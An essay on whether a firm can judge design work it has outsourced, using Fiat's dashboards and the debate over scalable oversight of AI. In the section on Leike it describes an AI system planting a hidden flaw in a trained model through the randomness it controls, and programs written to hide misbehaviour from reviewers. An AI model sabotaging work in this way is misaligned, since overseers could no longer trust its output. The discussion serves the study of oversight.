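# Whether a firm can judge work it can no longer perform itself

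## What judging delegated work involves

Delegated work is work that one party pays for and another carries out. Manufacturers delegate a great deal. A typical passenger car has more than 30,000 components, according to Takeishi's *Knowledge Partitioning in the Inter-Firm Division of Labor* (1999), and in Japan, where he did his research, suppliers are heavily involved in developing new vehicles. The buyer still has to specify what it wants and judge whether it has received it. Researchers disagree about how much expertise that takes. A similar disagreement has arisen over scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot do or check unaided.

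In the 1990s Fiat stopped designing its own dashboards and began buying them ready designed, keeping only dashboard engineers who dealt with the suppliers, according to *How to avoid innovation competence loss in R&D outsourcing* (Zirpoli and Becker, 2017). This is a lot to hand over. The trade publication Just Auto describes the cockpit, meaning the dashboard and what sits behind it, as the most complex single module in a modern vehicle, because it includes the instrument panel, the heating and ventilation, and the core of the electrical system. For the first few years after a carmaker makes this change, the people who check the supplier's drawings used to make such drawings themselves. Fifteen years later that is probably no longer true, which raises the question of whether the carmaker can still tell a good dashboard from a bad one.

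### Five tasks

Judging delegated work involves specifying the work, choosing who does it, monitoring it, accepting or rejecting the result, and finding the cause when it fails. A firm may be competent at some of these tasks and poor at others.

The specification states what the dashboard must achieve, for whoever designs it. Part of writing it is fairly mechanical. Ulrich (1995), in *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm*, gives the example of the joint between the box and the bed of a trailer, where the specification lists the dimensions of the contact surfaces, the positions and sizes of the bolt holes and the greatest force the joint must bear. A dashboard has many such joints, and the carmaker knows them because it designs the body around them. The harder part is anticipating faults that nobody thinks to write down until they have occurred once, such as a reflection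 in the windscreen when the sun is low, or a trim panel that creaks after a cold winter. People disagree about whether an engineer must have designed dashboards to think of these faults, or need only have read enough customer complaints.

To choose a supplier, the carmaker compares offers, each with a price and a set of promises. Takeishi's measure of how well carmakers worked with their suppliers included whether the carmaker examined the supplier's first cost estimate very carefully from the beginning of the project. That requires some idea of what a moulded panel, or the tool that moulds it, should cost. Without that knowledge, the carmaker can rely on the supplier's record on earlier models, until the supplier offers something it has never made before.

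Following the work means catching problems while they are still cheap to fix. Takeishi's measure also counted whether the carmaker looked early at the supplier's manufacturing process and at whether the design would be easy to make. The dashboard buyer does this largely in meetings, where someone has to ask the supplier's engineers awkward questions and recognise poor answers.

When the design arrives, the carmaker must accept it or send it back. Takeishi rated the quality of a finished design on several items, including performance, cost, conformance to the design, and how well the part worked with neighbouring parts. The carmaker can test much of this by heating, shaking and crashing the dashboard. But a dashboard can meet the whole specification and still be bad if the specification left something out, and then only a person who sees what is missing will reject it.

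The last part of judging delegated work is diagnosing faults. If cars come back with a buzz behind the glovebox at motorway speed, the cause may be the dashboard's fixings, the stiffness of the body, the blower motor or the carmaker's own specification. Each supplier has a reason to blame somebody else's part, because the cause determines who pays for the redesign. A buyer that cannot work out the cause has to rely on someone else's explanation.

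### Knowledge of parts and knowledge of the whole

These tasks draw on two kinds of knowledge, which Henderson and Clark (1990) distinguish in *Architectural Innovation* using the example of a room fan. The fan has a blade, a motor, a guard, a control system and a housing. Component knowledge covers the basic idea behind each part, such as using an electric motor to turn the blade, and how a particular part carries out that idea. Architectural knowledge covers how the parts fit and work together to move air around a room.

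A firm can understand a product's components without understanding how they work together. For example, a firm might make large ceiling fans, with the motor hidden from view and insulated to reduce noise. If it improves the blade or fits a stronger motor, it adds to its component knowledge, and its knowledge of how the parts work together stays the same. Then a competitor introduces a portable fan. The blade, motor and controls are largely the same, so what the firm knows about them still holds. But the motor and blade now share a small housing inside the room. Motor size, blade dimensions and the amount of air the fan can move affect each other in new ways, and so do the blade's performance and the weight of the housing. Some of what the firm knew about putting a fan together is now useless, and some may mislead it.

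Henderson and Clark use Xerox as their business example. Xerox had invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier, but when competitors brought out much smaller machines in the mid-1970s, it took almost eight years to respond and lost half its market share in that time. Xerox designed its copiers rather than buying them, so the case bears only indirectly on delegated work. It does suggest that a firm can know the parts thoroughly and still judge the whole badly. Henderson and Clark add that once an industry has settled on one basic design, architectural knowledge becomes part of a firm's routines, and the firm then has trouble recognising when that knowledge no longer serves. A buyer might have similar trouble recognising that it has lost some of its architectural knowledge.

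Takeishi applied the distinction to buying. From interviews, he listed eighteen things a carmaker's engineers should know about a part and sorted them into two groups. Component-specific knowledge covers the part's technology, cost and manufacture. Architectural knowledge covers how the part fits and works with other parts, and how to design it so that it is easy to make. The dashboard buyer needs mostly component-specific knowledge to question a price, but to trace a buzz it needs architectural knowledge at least as much.

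### Black boxes and modules

How much the buyer needs of each depends on the contract and the product. Under black-box sourcing, the carmaker sets the requirements and basic design, and the supplier does the detailed engineering. Takeishi places this between parts that the carmaker develops alone and parts that the supplier develops alone. In a March 1999 survey of Japanese suppliers that he reports, 128 of 151 answers concerned black-box parts. Earlier research by Clark and Fujimoto had found that the arrangement cut development time and engineering hours.

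Products differ in how much their parts depend on one another. In a modular product, the parts interact only through fixed interfaces, so a designer can change one without changing the others. In an integral product, changing one part alters how others perform. Ulrich's stricter definition of a modular product adds that each part carries out exactly one function. He illustrates the difference with two trailers. One has a box to keep the weather off the cargo, a bed to carry the load, and separate springs, wheels and hitch. The other consists mainly of two slotted half-shells. The strip of material between two slots acts as a spring, so the shell that keeps out the rain is also part of the suspension. Even the trailer with separate parts can become integral at a joint. If the box grips the edge of the bed in a slot, thickening the bed for heavier loads requires a new box.

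Ulrich's example of a modular part in a car is the radio, which does one job and is independent of the components around it. The dashboard that holds the radio fits the description less well, because air ducts, wiring, airbags and the body all meet there. Ulrich grants that neighbouring parts nearly always depend on each other to some extent, and that most real products are only partly modular. How a part is designed also differs from how a firm buys it. MacDuffie (2013), in *Modularity-as-Property, Modularization-as-Process, and ‘Modularity’-as-Frame*, treats modularity as a property of a design, and modularization as a process that affects designs and also shapes the boundaries between firms. A carmaker may order its dashboard as one "module" from one supplier even though the dashboard still depends closely on the rest of the car. Such a dashboard may perform well on the supplier's test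 bench but poorly in the vehicle, so the buyer cannot judge it on its own as it would judge a radio.

### Never did it, stopped doing it, or left

People who argue about whether the carmaker can judge a dashboard it no longer designs may have any of three questions in mind.

The question may be whether a person who has never designed a dashboard can judge one. The answer depends on what designing dashboards teaches an engineer that instruction and years of looking at other people's dashboards cannot.

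The question may be whether a person who designed dashboards for years, and then stopped, can still judge them. Such a person has had the experience but may have forgotten what they learned. The technology may also have changed. An engineer who last designed a dashboard before touchscreens could remember everything and still be out of date.

The question may instead be about the firm. A carmaker can lose its ability to judge dashboard designs without any individual forgetting anything, if its experienced designers retire or go to work for the supplier and their replacements have never designed a dashboard. It can also lose that ability while it still employs people with the right knowledge. *Beyond product architecture* (Becker and Zirpoli, 2011) found that engineers in Fiat's research centres had deep knowledge of components at a time when the teams developing cars lacked it. However, a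 firm that has stopped designing can still hire people who learned to design elsewhere.

Takeishi, building on work by Fine and Whitney, draws a related distinction between who does a task and who holds the knowledge for it. A carmaker depends on a supplier for capacity if it buys dashboards because its own designers are busy, and for knowledge if it buys them because it could not design one. The contract may look the same in both cases, and a firm can drift from one kind of dependence to the other without signing a new one.

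Evidence on outsourcing often does not separate the three questions. In the 1999 survey, suppliers rated from 1 to 5 how much their main customer knew about the part. For component-specific knowledge, the average was 4.24 where the carmaker developed the part itself, 3.61 under black-box sourcing, and 2.71 where the supplier developed everything. Architectural knowledge fell less steeply, from 4.22 to 3.89 to 3.09. Takeishi interprets this as a sign that knowledge declines as work is outsourced, which may be right. But the survey compared different parts at a single date, and only six answers concerned parts that the supplier developed alone. Scores could be lower because engineers forgot what they knew, because engineers left, or because carmakers outsourced parts they had never understood well.

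### Measuring a judge

A judge can accept flawed work or reject sound work, so measuring the ability to judge takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of flawed work that the judge rejects. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that the judge rejects. A judge can easily make either number look good by ignoring the other. For example, a carmaker that rejected every dashboard would have a hit rate of 100%, but its false-alarm rate would also be 100%.

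An invented example shows how the two combine. Suppose suppliers submit 100 designs, of which 20 are flawed, and the carmaker's false-alarm rate is 10%. It then turns away 8 of the 80 sound designs and accepts 72. With a hit rate of 90% it catches 18 of the flawed designs and lets 2 through, so 2 of the 74 designs it accepts are flawed, or 2.7%. If the hit rate drops to 60%, it lets 8 through, and 8 of 80 accepted designs are flawed, or 10%. In general, if *p* is the share of submitted designs that are flawed, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the flawed share of what the carmaker accepts is

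*p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Now let the suppliers be very good, so that only 2 designs in 100 are flawed, and keep everything else the same.

| Flawed designs per 100 submitted | Hit rate | Flawed designs accepted | All designs accepted | Flawed share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 2 | 74 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 60% | 8 | 80 | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.2 | 88.4 | 0.2% |
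| 2 | 60% | 0.8 | 89.0 | 0.9% |

With good suppliers, less than 1% of the work that even the weaker judge accepts is flawed. The weaker judge accepts 0.6 more flawed designs per 100 submitted than the better one, so a carmaker that commissioned ten designs a year would wait about seventeen years, on average, for one extra bad dashboard. Poor judgement does little harm while suppliers are good, and the firm can easily fail to notice it. The better judge may even look like a nuisance, because 9.8 of the 11.6 designs per 100 that it sends back are sound. A manager reviewing those rejections would see experts who mostly hold up good work.

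The example optimistically assumes that the suppliers' quality stays fixed. A supplier that realises its customer cannot tell sound designs from flawed ones has less reason to take care, so the share of flawed designs may rise just when the carmaker is least able to catch them. The example also ignores the loss when a buyer rejects sound work or is afraid to order it. A supplier's sales manager told Takeishi that one carmaker, which relied on the supplier for design and lacked "the capability to evaluate the component", always lagged behind the leading carmakers in fitting new technology. The manager sold new technology, so he may have been quick to blame the customer, but a count of faulty parts would never include the loss he describes.

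An engineer at one carmaker told Takeishi that after his firm passed the design of some components to suppliers, it generally got very good designs for a few years. Then, he said, its own engineers' knowledge faded, and quality no longer improved the way the firm had expected it to. Suppliers may well notice this loss of knowledge before the buyer does. In a 1995 survey by Liker and colleagues, which Takeishi cites, about 22% of American subsystem suppliers complained that their customer lacked technical knowledge, compared with about 9% of Japanese suppliers and 5% of Toyota's.

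## The view that judging takes less than doing

People who think a carmaker can judge dashboards it no longer designs usually start from ordinary experience. Most drivers could not design a dashboard, but within a week of buying a car they can tell whether its speedometer is hard to read. On this view, a firm that buys the work still needs expertise, but less than its supplier does, or a kind that is easier to keep. Computer scientists, management scholars and sociologists have each defended a version of this claim, covering different parts of the buying firm's job.

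### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

Mathematics has the clearest examples. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. This is practically impossible, but if the person proposed two numbers, a computer could multiply them and compare the result with the original product in a split second. The checker doesn't need to retrace the solver's steps. Cook remarks that people tend to picture the checker doing so, and therefore expect checking to take about as much work as solving.

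Sudoku works the same way. To check a finished grid, a person confirms that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. A solver who starts with 50 empty cells faces 9^50 ways of filling them, or about 5 × 10^47. Good solvers rule out almost all of these without trying them, but with every known method, the work of solving can grow far faster than the work of checking as grids get larger.

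In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. A problem belongs to NP if there is a checking procedure *V* such that a puzzle *x* has a solution exactly when *V* accepts some proposed solution *w*, where both the length of *w* and the running time of *V* stay below a fixed power of the length of *x*. In Sudoku, *x* is the printed puzzle and *w* is the completed grid. The fixed power keeps the work manageable as puzzles grow. If the limit is the cube of the length, doubling the length multiplies the limit by eight. P is the part of NP that a computer can also solve within such a limit. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve, though nobody has proved it.

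In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei looks for the same gap outside mathematics. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly check that the site works. Wei also lists tasks where checking takes as much work as doing, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing your own. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it does people any good would take years.

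Wei names five properties that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, they can check one in seconds, they can check many at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He expects AI systems to learn every solvable task that is easy to verify. His list can also help a buyer assess the different qualities of a dashboard separately.

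| Wei's property | Bolt holes in the right place | No creaking after several winters |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is good | Yes | Mostly |
| Quick to check | Yes | No, even with artificial ageing |
| Many can be checked at once | Yes | Only with many test rigs |
| Check tracks real quality | Closely | Loosely, since roads and climates vary |
| Solutions can be ranked | Yes, by the size of the error | Roughly, by noise and how soon it starts |

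A buyer can also make work easier to check by preparing in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a program. Once somebody has written the tests, people who could not have written them can run them. This helps a carmaker that has just stopped designing dashboards, because it still owns the tests its designers wrote. But when dashboards change, somebody will have to think of new tests.

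### Flaws the buyer does not look for

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), objects that the mathematics supports a much weaker conclusion than people draw from it. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, some of these problems are hard to solve, but that doesn't establish how many of the problems people care about are easy to check. Wentworth also gives an example where judging is harder than doing. Any programmer can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops.

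In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) considers the things in his house, including his keyboard, carpet, water bottle and refrigerator. He expects that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to remove flaws that buyers do not notice. A desk and screen can give their owner a sore neck hours later, and the owner may take a long time to work out the cause. Similarly, a dashboard control that is slightly too far away may bother nobody on a test drive but annoy the car's owner for ten years.

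Wentworth gives no count of how often this happens. One commenter on his post reports the opposite experience, saying that when they learn more about popular products, they mostly discover clever features they had not appreciated. The commenter adds that a buyer with limited time can make a good purchase even if an expert with unlimited time could improve the product. Neither side offers the close study of many ordinary goods that would be needed to settle the matter.

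Other examples in that discussion are closer to the firm's problem. Suppose someone building an app pays a contractor to write a large chunk of its code. Formal verification tools can in principle prove that the code does what the buyer wants, but the buyer first has to state what that is in a formal language, which may be as much work as writing the code. In another example, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that the company can build only once, and the product fails. Even afterwards, the worker who made the yellow connector cannot tell whether it was at fault, and finding out would be a large project in itself.

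Defenders of the view have a reply to the problem of the program that may never stop. One of them compares it to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anybody can do that by making a twelve-inch pile. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and some thought about what "tall" means for a heap of sand, but a buyer who receives such a pile can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a buyer who cannot tell whether a program will stop can ask for a plainer one. The buyer needs only to recognise some clearly good work and refuse the rest.

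This is a sensible policy, and much purchasing probably works this way. But it raises the false-alarm rate, because the buyer also sends back sound work that it cannot follow. That matters little with sand, but a carmaker that refuses every dashboard its engineers find obscure will lose months, and its suppliers may learn to offer it only familiar designs. Takeishi's sales manager, who complained of a customer always behind with new technology, may have been describing something similar.

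The policy also depends on the buyer having doubts. Another commenter on Wentworth's post observes that a reviewer who is unsure about a piece of work can ask for an explanation, so the dangerous work is flawed work that the reviewer confidently approves. The buyer of the sand knows that height matters and asks for more of it, but Wentworth had no doubts about his refrigerator and so had nothing to ask for.

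Wentworth is arguing with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who holds that in research and development, verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field. In Christiano's view, a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. Verifying that a company has built a good graphics processor is also much easier than building one, he says, certainly if the buyer can run experiments on it. For software, he adds the conditions that the buyer should be able to use the program, get clear explanations of what the programmers did and why, and have them write good tests.

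Wentworth suspects that Christiano believes something stronger, that checking is generally easy. People sympathetic to Christiano reject this, and say that Wentworth's refrigerator would count against their view only if building a better refrigerator were easier than noticing the flaw. The two claims do differ, but a carmaker has to care about the stronger one. Suppose judging a dashboard takes a tenth of the knowledge that designing one takes. Judging is then far easier than designing, but a carmaker that has kept only a twentieth of that knowledge will still accept bad dashboards.

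Wentworth also distrusts everyday experience here, arguing that people mostly outsource work that is easy to check because that is the work they can outsource successfully. If so, a firm's success with the first parts it outsourced is little evidence of how well it will do with the last.

### Fixed interfaces

Management scholars also think the buyer needs less expertise, but because it may not have to check most of the work. Ron Sanchez and Joseph Mahoney (1996), in *Modularity, Flexibility, and Knowledge Management in Product and Organization Design*, argue that when a firm fully specifies the interfaces between parts at the start and then doesn't change them, the interfaces replace much of the coordinating that managers would otherwise do. Each supplier knows what its part must connect to and what it must deliver, so suppliers can work at the same time without the buyer supervising them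 closely. The buyer can concentrate on learning how the parts should fit together, while the suppliers learn about the parts.

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark make a similar argument in *Design Rules* (2000). They separate a product's visible design rules, which everyone working on it has to know, from the information hidden inside each module, which only that module's designers need. The visible rules cover which modules exist, how they connect, and how to test whether a module meets the rules. Their main historical example is the IBM System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. Because its parts connected through common rules, other companies could later sell disk drives that plugged into IBM's machines. Customers did not need to know how to design a disk drive to plug one in, see how it performed and compare its price with IBM's.

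Modularity helps most with finding faults. A mechanic who knows almost nothing about radios can test a crackling car radio by fitting another one. If the crackling stops, the first radio was probably faulty. Modularity also makes it easier to choose parts by comparison, since several suppliers can offer ones that fit the same space.

Baldwin and Clark calculate how much a buyer gains from that choice. In a simple version of their model, a new design's value relative to the current one follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The buyer keeps the best design available, which may be the current one. The expected gain is about 0.40σ with one new design and about 0.68σ with two. These figures assume the buyer ranks the designs perfectly.

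Now suppose that the buyer's ratings are imperfect and have a correlation of *r* with true value. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, and the buyer takes the highest-rated new design whenever it rates it above the current one, the expected gain is

*r* × *Q*(*k*) × σ,

where *k* is the number of new designs and *Q*(*k*) is the figure for a perfect judge, so *Q*(1) is about 0.40 and *Q*(2) about 0.68. A buyer with *r* = 0.6 who looks at two designs can expect a gain of 0.41σ, about the same as a perfect judge who looks at one. So a firm can make up for some lost expertise by inviting another supplier to compete, which counts in favour of the view. There are limits, though. Paying two suppliers to design a whole dashboard is expensive. If *r* falls to zero, extra suppliers add nothing. And if every supplier neglects the same quality because no customer ever asks about it, the buyer will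 be choosing among dashboards that all have the same flaw.

The argument from fixed interfaces depends on the interfaces capturing nearly everything that passes between the parts. A radio's interfaces more or less do. Fiat relied on modularity when it handed design work to suppliers, but a dashboard depends on the rest of the car in ways that are hard to specify in an interface. Someone at the buyer also has to choose the interfaces and notice when a new technology has made them unsuitable.

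### Learning to judge by talking

Even with good interfaces, the carmaker's engineers have to recognise a poor answer from the supplier. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have a theory of how someone could learn to do that without designing anything. *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to practise a skill, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as its practitioners do. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners and cannot get it from books alone. Collins and Evans think that managers of large scientific projects and many peer reviewers rely on it, since these people often judge work in specialities they have never practised.

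Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time, but had never done their research. In a version of Alan Turing's imitation game, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions about the field, and Collins and a second physicist in the field each answered them. Nine other researchers in the field then read both sets of answers, without names, and tried to pick out the real physicist. Seven could not decide, and the other two picked Collins.

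This is only one man answering seven questions, but it shows that someone who does not practise a field can learn to discuss it well enough to pass as a member. It does not show that he can also judge the work, because nobody gave Collins a flawed detector design mixed in with sound ones and counted the flaws he caught. His test was closer to following the work than to deciding whether to accept it, since a person who can give the answers a physicist would give can presumably also tell when somebody else's answer is wrong.

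The carmaker's engineers would also learn in less favourable conditions than Collins did. He talked to many physicists, who disagreed with one another in front of him and were not trying to sell him anything. A dashboard buyer may talk mainly to one supplier's engineers, and learn from them which questions are sensible to ask. Collins also spent decades learning, and a firm that moves its purchasing engineers to a new part every three years will not give them time to become fluent. Still, if Collins and Evans are right, the firm can stop designing dashboards and still judge them, as long as it keeps a few people in constant conversation with dashboard designers, preferably at more than one company.

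### Leike on evaluation and generation

Jan Leike makes the broadest case for this view in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written when he led alignment research at OpenAI. He proposes that AI systems should eventually do most alignment research, while people concentrate on evaluating what the systems produce. A carmaker makes much the same bet when it stops designing and keeps only the engineers who deal with suppliers. Leike bases his proposal on the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation", which he thinks holds across many areas of life.

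Some of Leike's examples are formal problems such as Sudoku. Others come from sport, where spectators who play badly can still see who is winning. Leike's explanation is that a game would not be worth watching if the audience couldn't tell. This limits what the example can prove, because it implies that sports become popular partly for being easy to judge, and nobody chose dashboards for that reason.

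His examples from shopping are more useful. Comparing smartphones is far easier than building a better one, and this is true of vague qualities, such as how pleasant a phone is to hold, as well as memory and screen resolution. Nutritional supplements are harder to judge. They often lack the benefits or the ingredients that their makers claim, and some are contaminated, but finding out takes expensive laboratory equipment. Most buyers can only take the pills and see how they feel, and low-quality products flood the market. Supplement buyers are as intelligent as phone buyers, but they learn much less from using the product. Phone buyers can also read reviews by earlier customers, while a carmaker ordering a new dashboard for a new car has no such reviews.

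Leike also uses employment as an example. A company has to know whether its employees are helping it, but it would be uneconomical to spend as long evaluating their work as they spend doing it. If evaluation were not easier than doing the work, he argues, promotions and dismissals would be more or less random, and companies that skipped evaluation would outcompete those that did it. The carmaker's senior managers likewise had to judge dashboards when its own staff designed them, and many of those managers had presumably never designed one. But they could ask a colleague who had, and that colleague may leave once the firm stops doing the design work.

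Leike's only figures come from academic research, which he admits is notoriously hard to evaluate. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers together might spend 12 hours judging it. In an experiment run by the conference, separate committees judged the same papers and agreed on whether to accept or reject them 77% of the time. Leike calls this incredibly high agreement for about a hundredth of the effort.

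The 77% agreement is less impressive when compared with chance. Suppose that each committee accepts a quarter of the papers. Two committees that chose at random would then agree 62.5% of the time, because both would reject 56.25% of papers and both would accept 6.25%. At 77% agreement, the reviewers clearly do better than chance, but of the 25 papers in every 100 that each committee accepts, the other would reject 11.5, or 46%. Leike reports closer agreement, 94%, on accepting the papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight. Agreement is also a poor measure of how often reviewers are right, since two committees can miss the same flaw.

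Leike also has an argument that does not depend on these numbers. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it again. The same reasoning applies to engineering. Carmakers copy good ideas from each other, so they must be able to recognise at least some good ideas they did not come up with.

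He acknowledges that the principle has exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than determining whether a squiggle is yours. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether scrambled data contains one. He also warns that work may be much harder to evaluate when someone has designed it to deceive the evaluator. An AI system that wrote training code, for example, could plant a hidden flaw in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. Dashboard suppliers rarely sabotage their products, but one under pressure to cut costs may well cut them where the customer does not look.

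Leike is also unsure whether reviewing code is still easier than writing it if the reviewer isn't allowed to run it, as might be the case if the code could do harm. He suggests that it could then be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find a hidden flaw. Carmakers can test a supplier's part by fitting a prototype to a car and driving it, but only after the supplier has built the prototype, so they have nothing to test when they compare offers or look over early drawings.

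A judge can also get help finding flaws. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that people would struggle to find all the subtle bugs in a large program written by an AI system, but could much more easily tell whether a possible bug is real if a second system pointed it out. He had already been encouraged by early evidence that people who read a model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. A carmaker could similarly pay a rival supplier to criticise a dashboard design. The rival knows where dashboards go wrong and has a strong incentive to report flaws. It also has a reason to exaggerate, so the carmaker's engineers would still have to tell serious criticisms from petty ones. Defenders of the view think this is usually manageable. One of them looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople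 could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Sceptics answer that juries hear each side attack the other's evidence and still often get things wrong.

To settle the carmaker's case, a defender of the view would have to show that the carmaker can check the qualities that matter in a dashboard, early enough to act on what it finds. The carmaker can easily check the positions of the bolt holes, and it can see a reflection in the windscreen if somebody thinks to drive towards a low sun. But it cannot learn from any test of the finished dashboard whether the supplier could have made it for a tenth less, or whether a different design would have served drivers better. Wentworth thinks that when human survival is at stake, a single vital property that people cannot check is enough to rule out handing the work over. A carmaker can tolerate the odd creak, so it need not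 be as strict, but it does have to know which qualities it is failing to check and how much they matter.

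## The view that judging depends on doing, and the case of Fiat

On the opposing view, a carmaker that stops designing dashboards gradually loses the knowledge it needs to notice which qualities it isn't checking. People who hold this view worry less about bolt holes than about what the specification leaves out and whether anyone at the firm would notice.

### What designing teaches

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully write down. For example, an engineer designing a trim panel for a dashboard might make the joints tight, only for the panel to creak on the first cold morning of winter testing because the plastic has shrunk more than the metal behind it. If she then loosens one joint, the panel may rattle on cobbles. After several panels she has a feel for how tight is too tight, but she would have trouble turning it into a rule, since it depends on the plastic,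 the length of the panel and what it is fixed to.

The same knowledge helps her judge other people's panels. She notices when a specification leaves out movement in the cold. When a supplier's drawing shows a long panel fixed rigidly at both ends, she asks about it. A colleague who has only managed contracts may see nothing wrong with the same drawing. He may know from customer complaints that panels creak, but he can't tell from them which dimension to question.

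Zirpoli and Becker give the example of knowing how to combine components into a car that does not vibrate at high speed. Citing earlier research, they argue that engineers can acquire such knowledge only through learning by doing. The word "only" matters because, if engineers could learn the same things by talking to designers or taking failed dashboards apart, a carmaker could stop designing and still keep its judgement.

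When the carmaker hands the panel to a supplier, the supplier's engineers hear the creak and work out the cause. The carmaker receives a panel that no longer creaks, and learns little. Zirpoli and Becker take from Takeishi the general point that when a firm decides who does the work, it also decides who gets the chance to learn from it. The people who write the carmaker's specifications miss another round of lessons each time, so their requirements and their questions in meetings become vaguer.

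Staff turnover alone could cause this decline. If, hypothetically, 8% of the carmaker's dashboard engineers left each year and none of their replacements had ever designed a dashboard, the share of the team with design experience would fall to 66% after five years, 43% after ten and 29% after fifteen. Such a slow decline would fit what Takeishi's engineer described, since his firm ran into trouble only after a few good years.

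### Absorptive capacity

Zirpoli and Becker think the carmaker would find it hard to make up the missed lessons by learning from its supplier. They draw on Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it, and it depends on what the firm already knows. If a supplier proposes a new plastic, an engineer who has designed panels can see which old compromises it would make unnecessary, while one who has not may understand the explanation but not know what to ask next.

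If this is right, losing knowledge makes the carmaker worse at judging the current dashboard. The carmaker also learns less from that dashboard, so it starts the next one further behind.

The argument conflicts with Collins and Evans's theory that long conversation with practitioners can substitute for practice. Carmakers try to encourage such conversation by seating suppliers' engineers next to their own. Fiat did this and also ran joint teams with its suppliers, but Becker and Zirpoli report that these measures partly failed, and conclude that the buyer's engineers must also do some design work. However, Zirpoli and Becker observe that engineers learn nothing from sitting together if they spend their days on project management and never discuss technical matters in depth. Collins could fairly reply that such engineers have not had the conversations his theory requires. It is therefore unclear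 from Fiat's experience whether its engineers needed to design more or to talk more with the suppliers' engineers.

Toyota is a more encouraging case. It relies heavily on suppliers, but according to research by Fine and Whitney that Zirpoli and Becker cite, it has never come to depend on them for knowledge. It still develops some component technology and designs tools and production equipment itself. This may be why so few of Toyota's suppliers complained in the 1995 survey that their customer lacked technical knowledge. But Toyota is also unusually good at organising its dealings with suppliers, so we can't tell how much of its success comes from doing design work itself. Its approach also requires heavy spending on in-house research and development.

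### Fiat hands over its designs

Becker and Zirpoli studied Fiat for over a decade, while it went from designing nearly everything in its cars to designing very little. Between 1997 and 2008 they conducted 77 interviews, totalling about 145 hours, with managers and engineers at Fiat, its two research centres and 16 of its main suppliers. (Their later paper counts 79 interviews.) Many of the Fiat interviewees dealt with their counterparts at the suppliers daily or weekly, so the researchers could compare both sides' accounts of the same work.

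*What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives more detail on the early years. It calls the carmaker "Alpha", but Zirpoli and Becker later cite it in their account of Fiat. In the late 1980s the company bought directly from more than 3,000 suppliers, most of them small firms that made components but designed few of them. Management began moving design work to suppliers in the early 1990s, and by the middle of the decade the company was ordering complete seats, dashboards and safety systems. It wanted to tie up less money in research facilities and to use what suppliers knew about new technologies, especially electronics.

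By the end of the 1990s, Fiat's suppliers were engineering up to 85% of a new car by value. That figure includes suppliers that Fiat owned, such as Magneti Marelli, so the share engineered outside the group was smaller, though still one of the highest in the industry.

Fiat did not intend to give up its ability to judge this work. Its Director of Vehicle Concept and Integration told Becker and Zirpoli in 2006 that the company had thought it could stay detached from the technology of many components and concentrate on "architectural" know-how. Fiat would decide what systems a car had and how they connected, and the suppliers would handle the inside of each one. Sanchez and Mahoney had recommended much the same division of labour. Fiat also adjusted how many suppliers competed for each system, but competition cannot make up for a poor specification that every bidder is trying to meet.

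The plan depended on each system having little effect on the others, and electronics made this less true. Separate groups of engineers used to design a car's fuel and air intake, its engine and its exhaust, one after another. A carmaker could buy a catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust gases, without knowing much about how to make one. Then carmakers added oxygen sensors to the exhaust, and software that used the sensors' readings to adjust the fuel supply. The fuel system, engine, converter, sensors and software now affected one another continuously. Engineers had to understand a good deal about each part to know how the whole would behave, just as Fiat was reducing its engineers' contact with the parts.

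About 3,200 people worked on Fiat's development projects. According to Becker and Zirpoli, the engineers among them had only a very vague idea of how to design the components they had to fit into the car. The director said that "you cannot integrate the performance of components you know very little about", and that a person who has never designed a component will find it very hard to understand its subtle interactions with the rest of the vehicle. A supplier's engineer said that customers without that experience would "never understand how we do it and really control what we do".

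Both men had experienced the problem, but in these remarks neither identifies a flaw that a Fiat engineer missed. The supplier's engineer may have been inclined to think his own craft hard to learn. The director spoke after Fiat had brought in new leaders and begun to reverse the policy he criticised, so he had no need to defend it.

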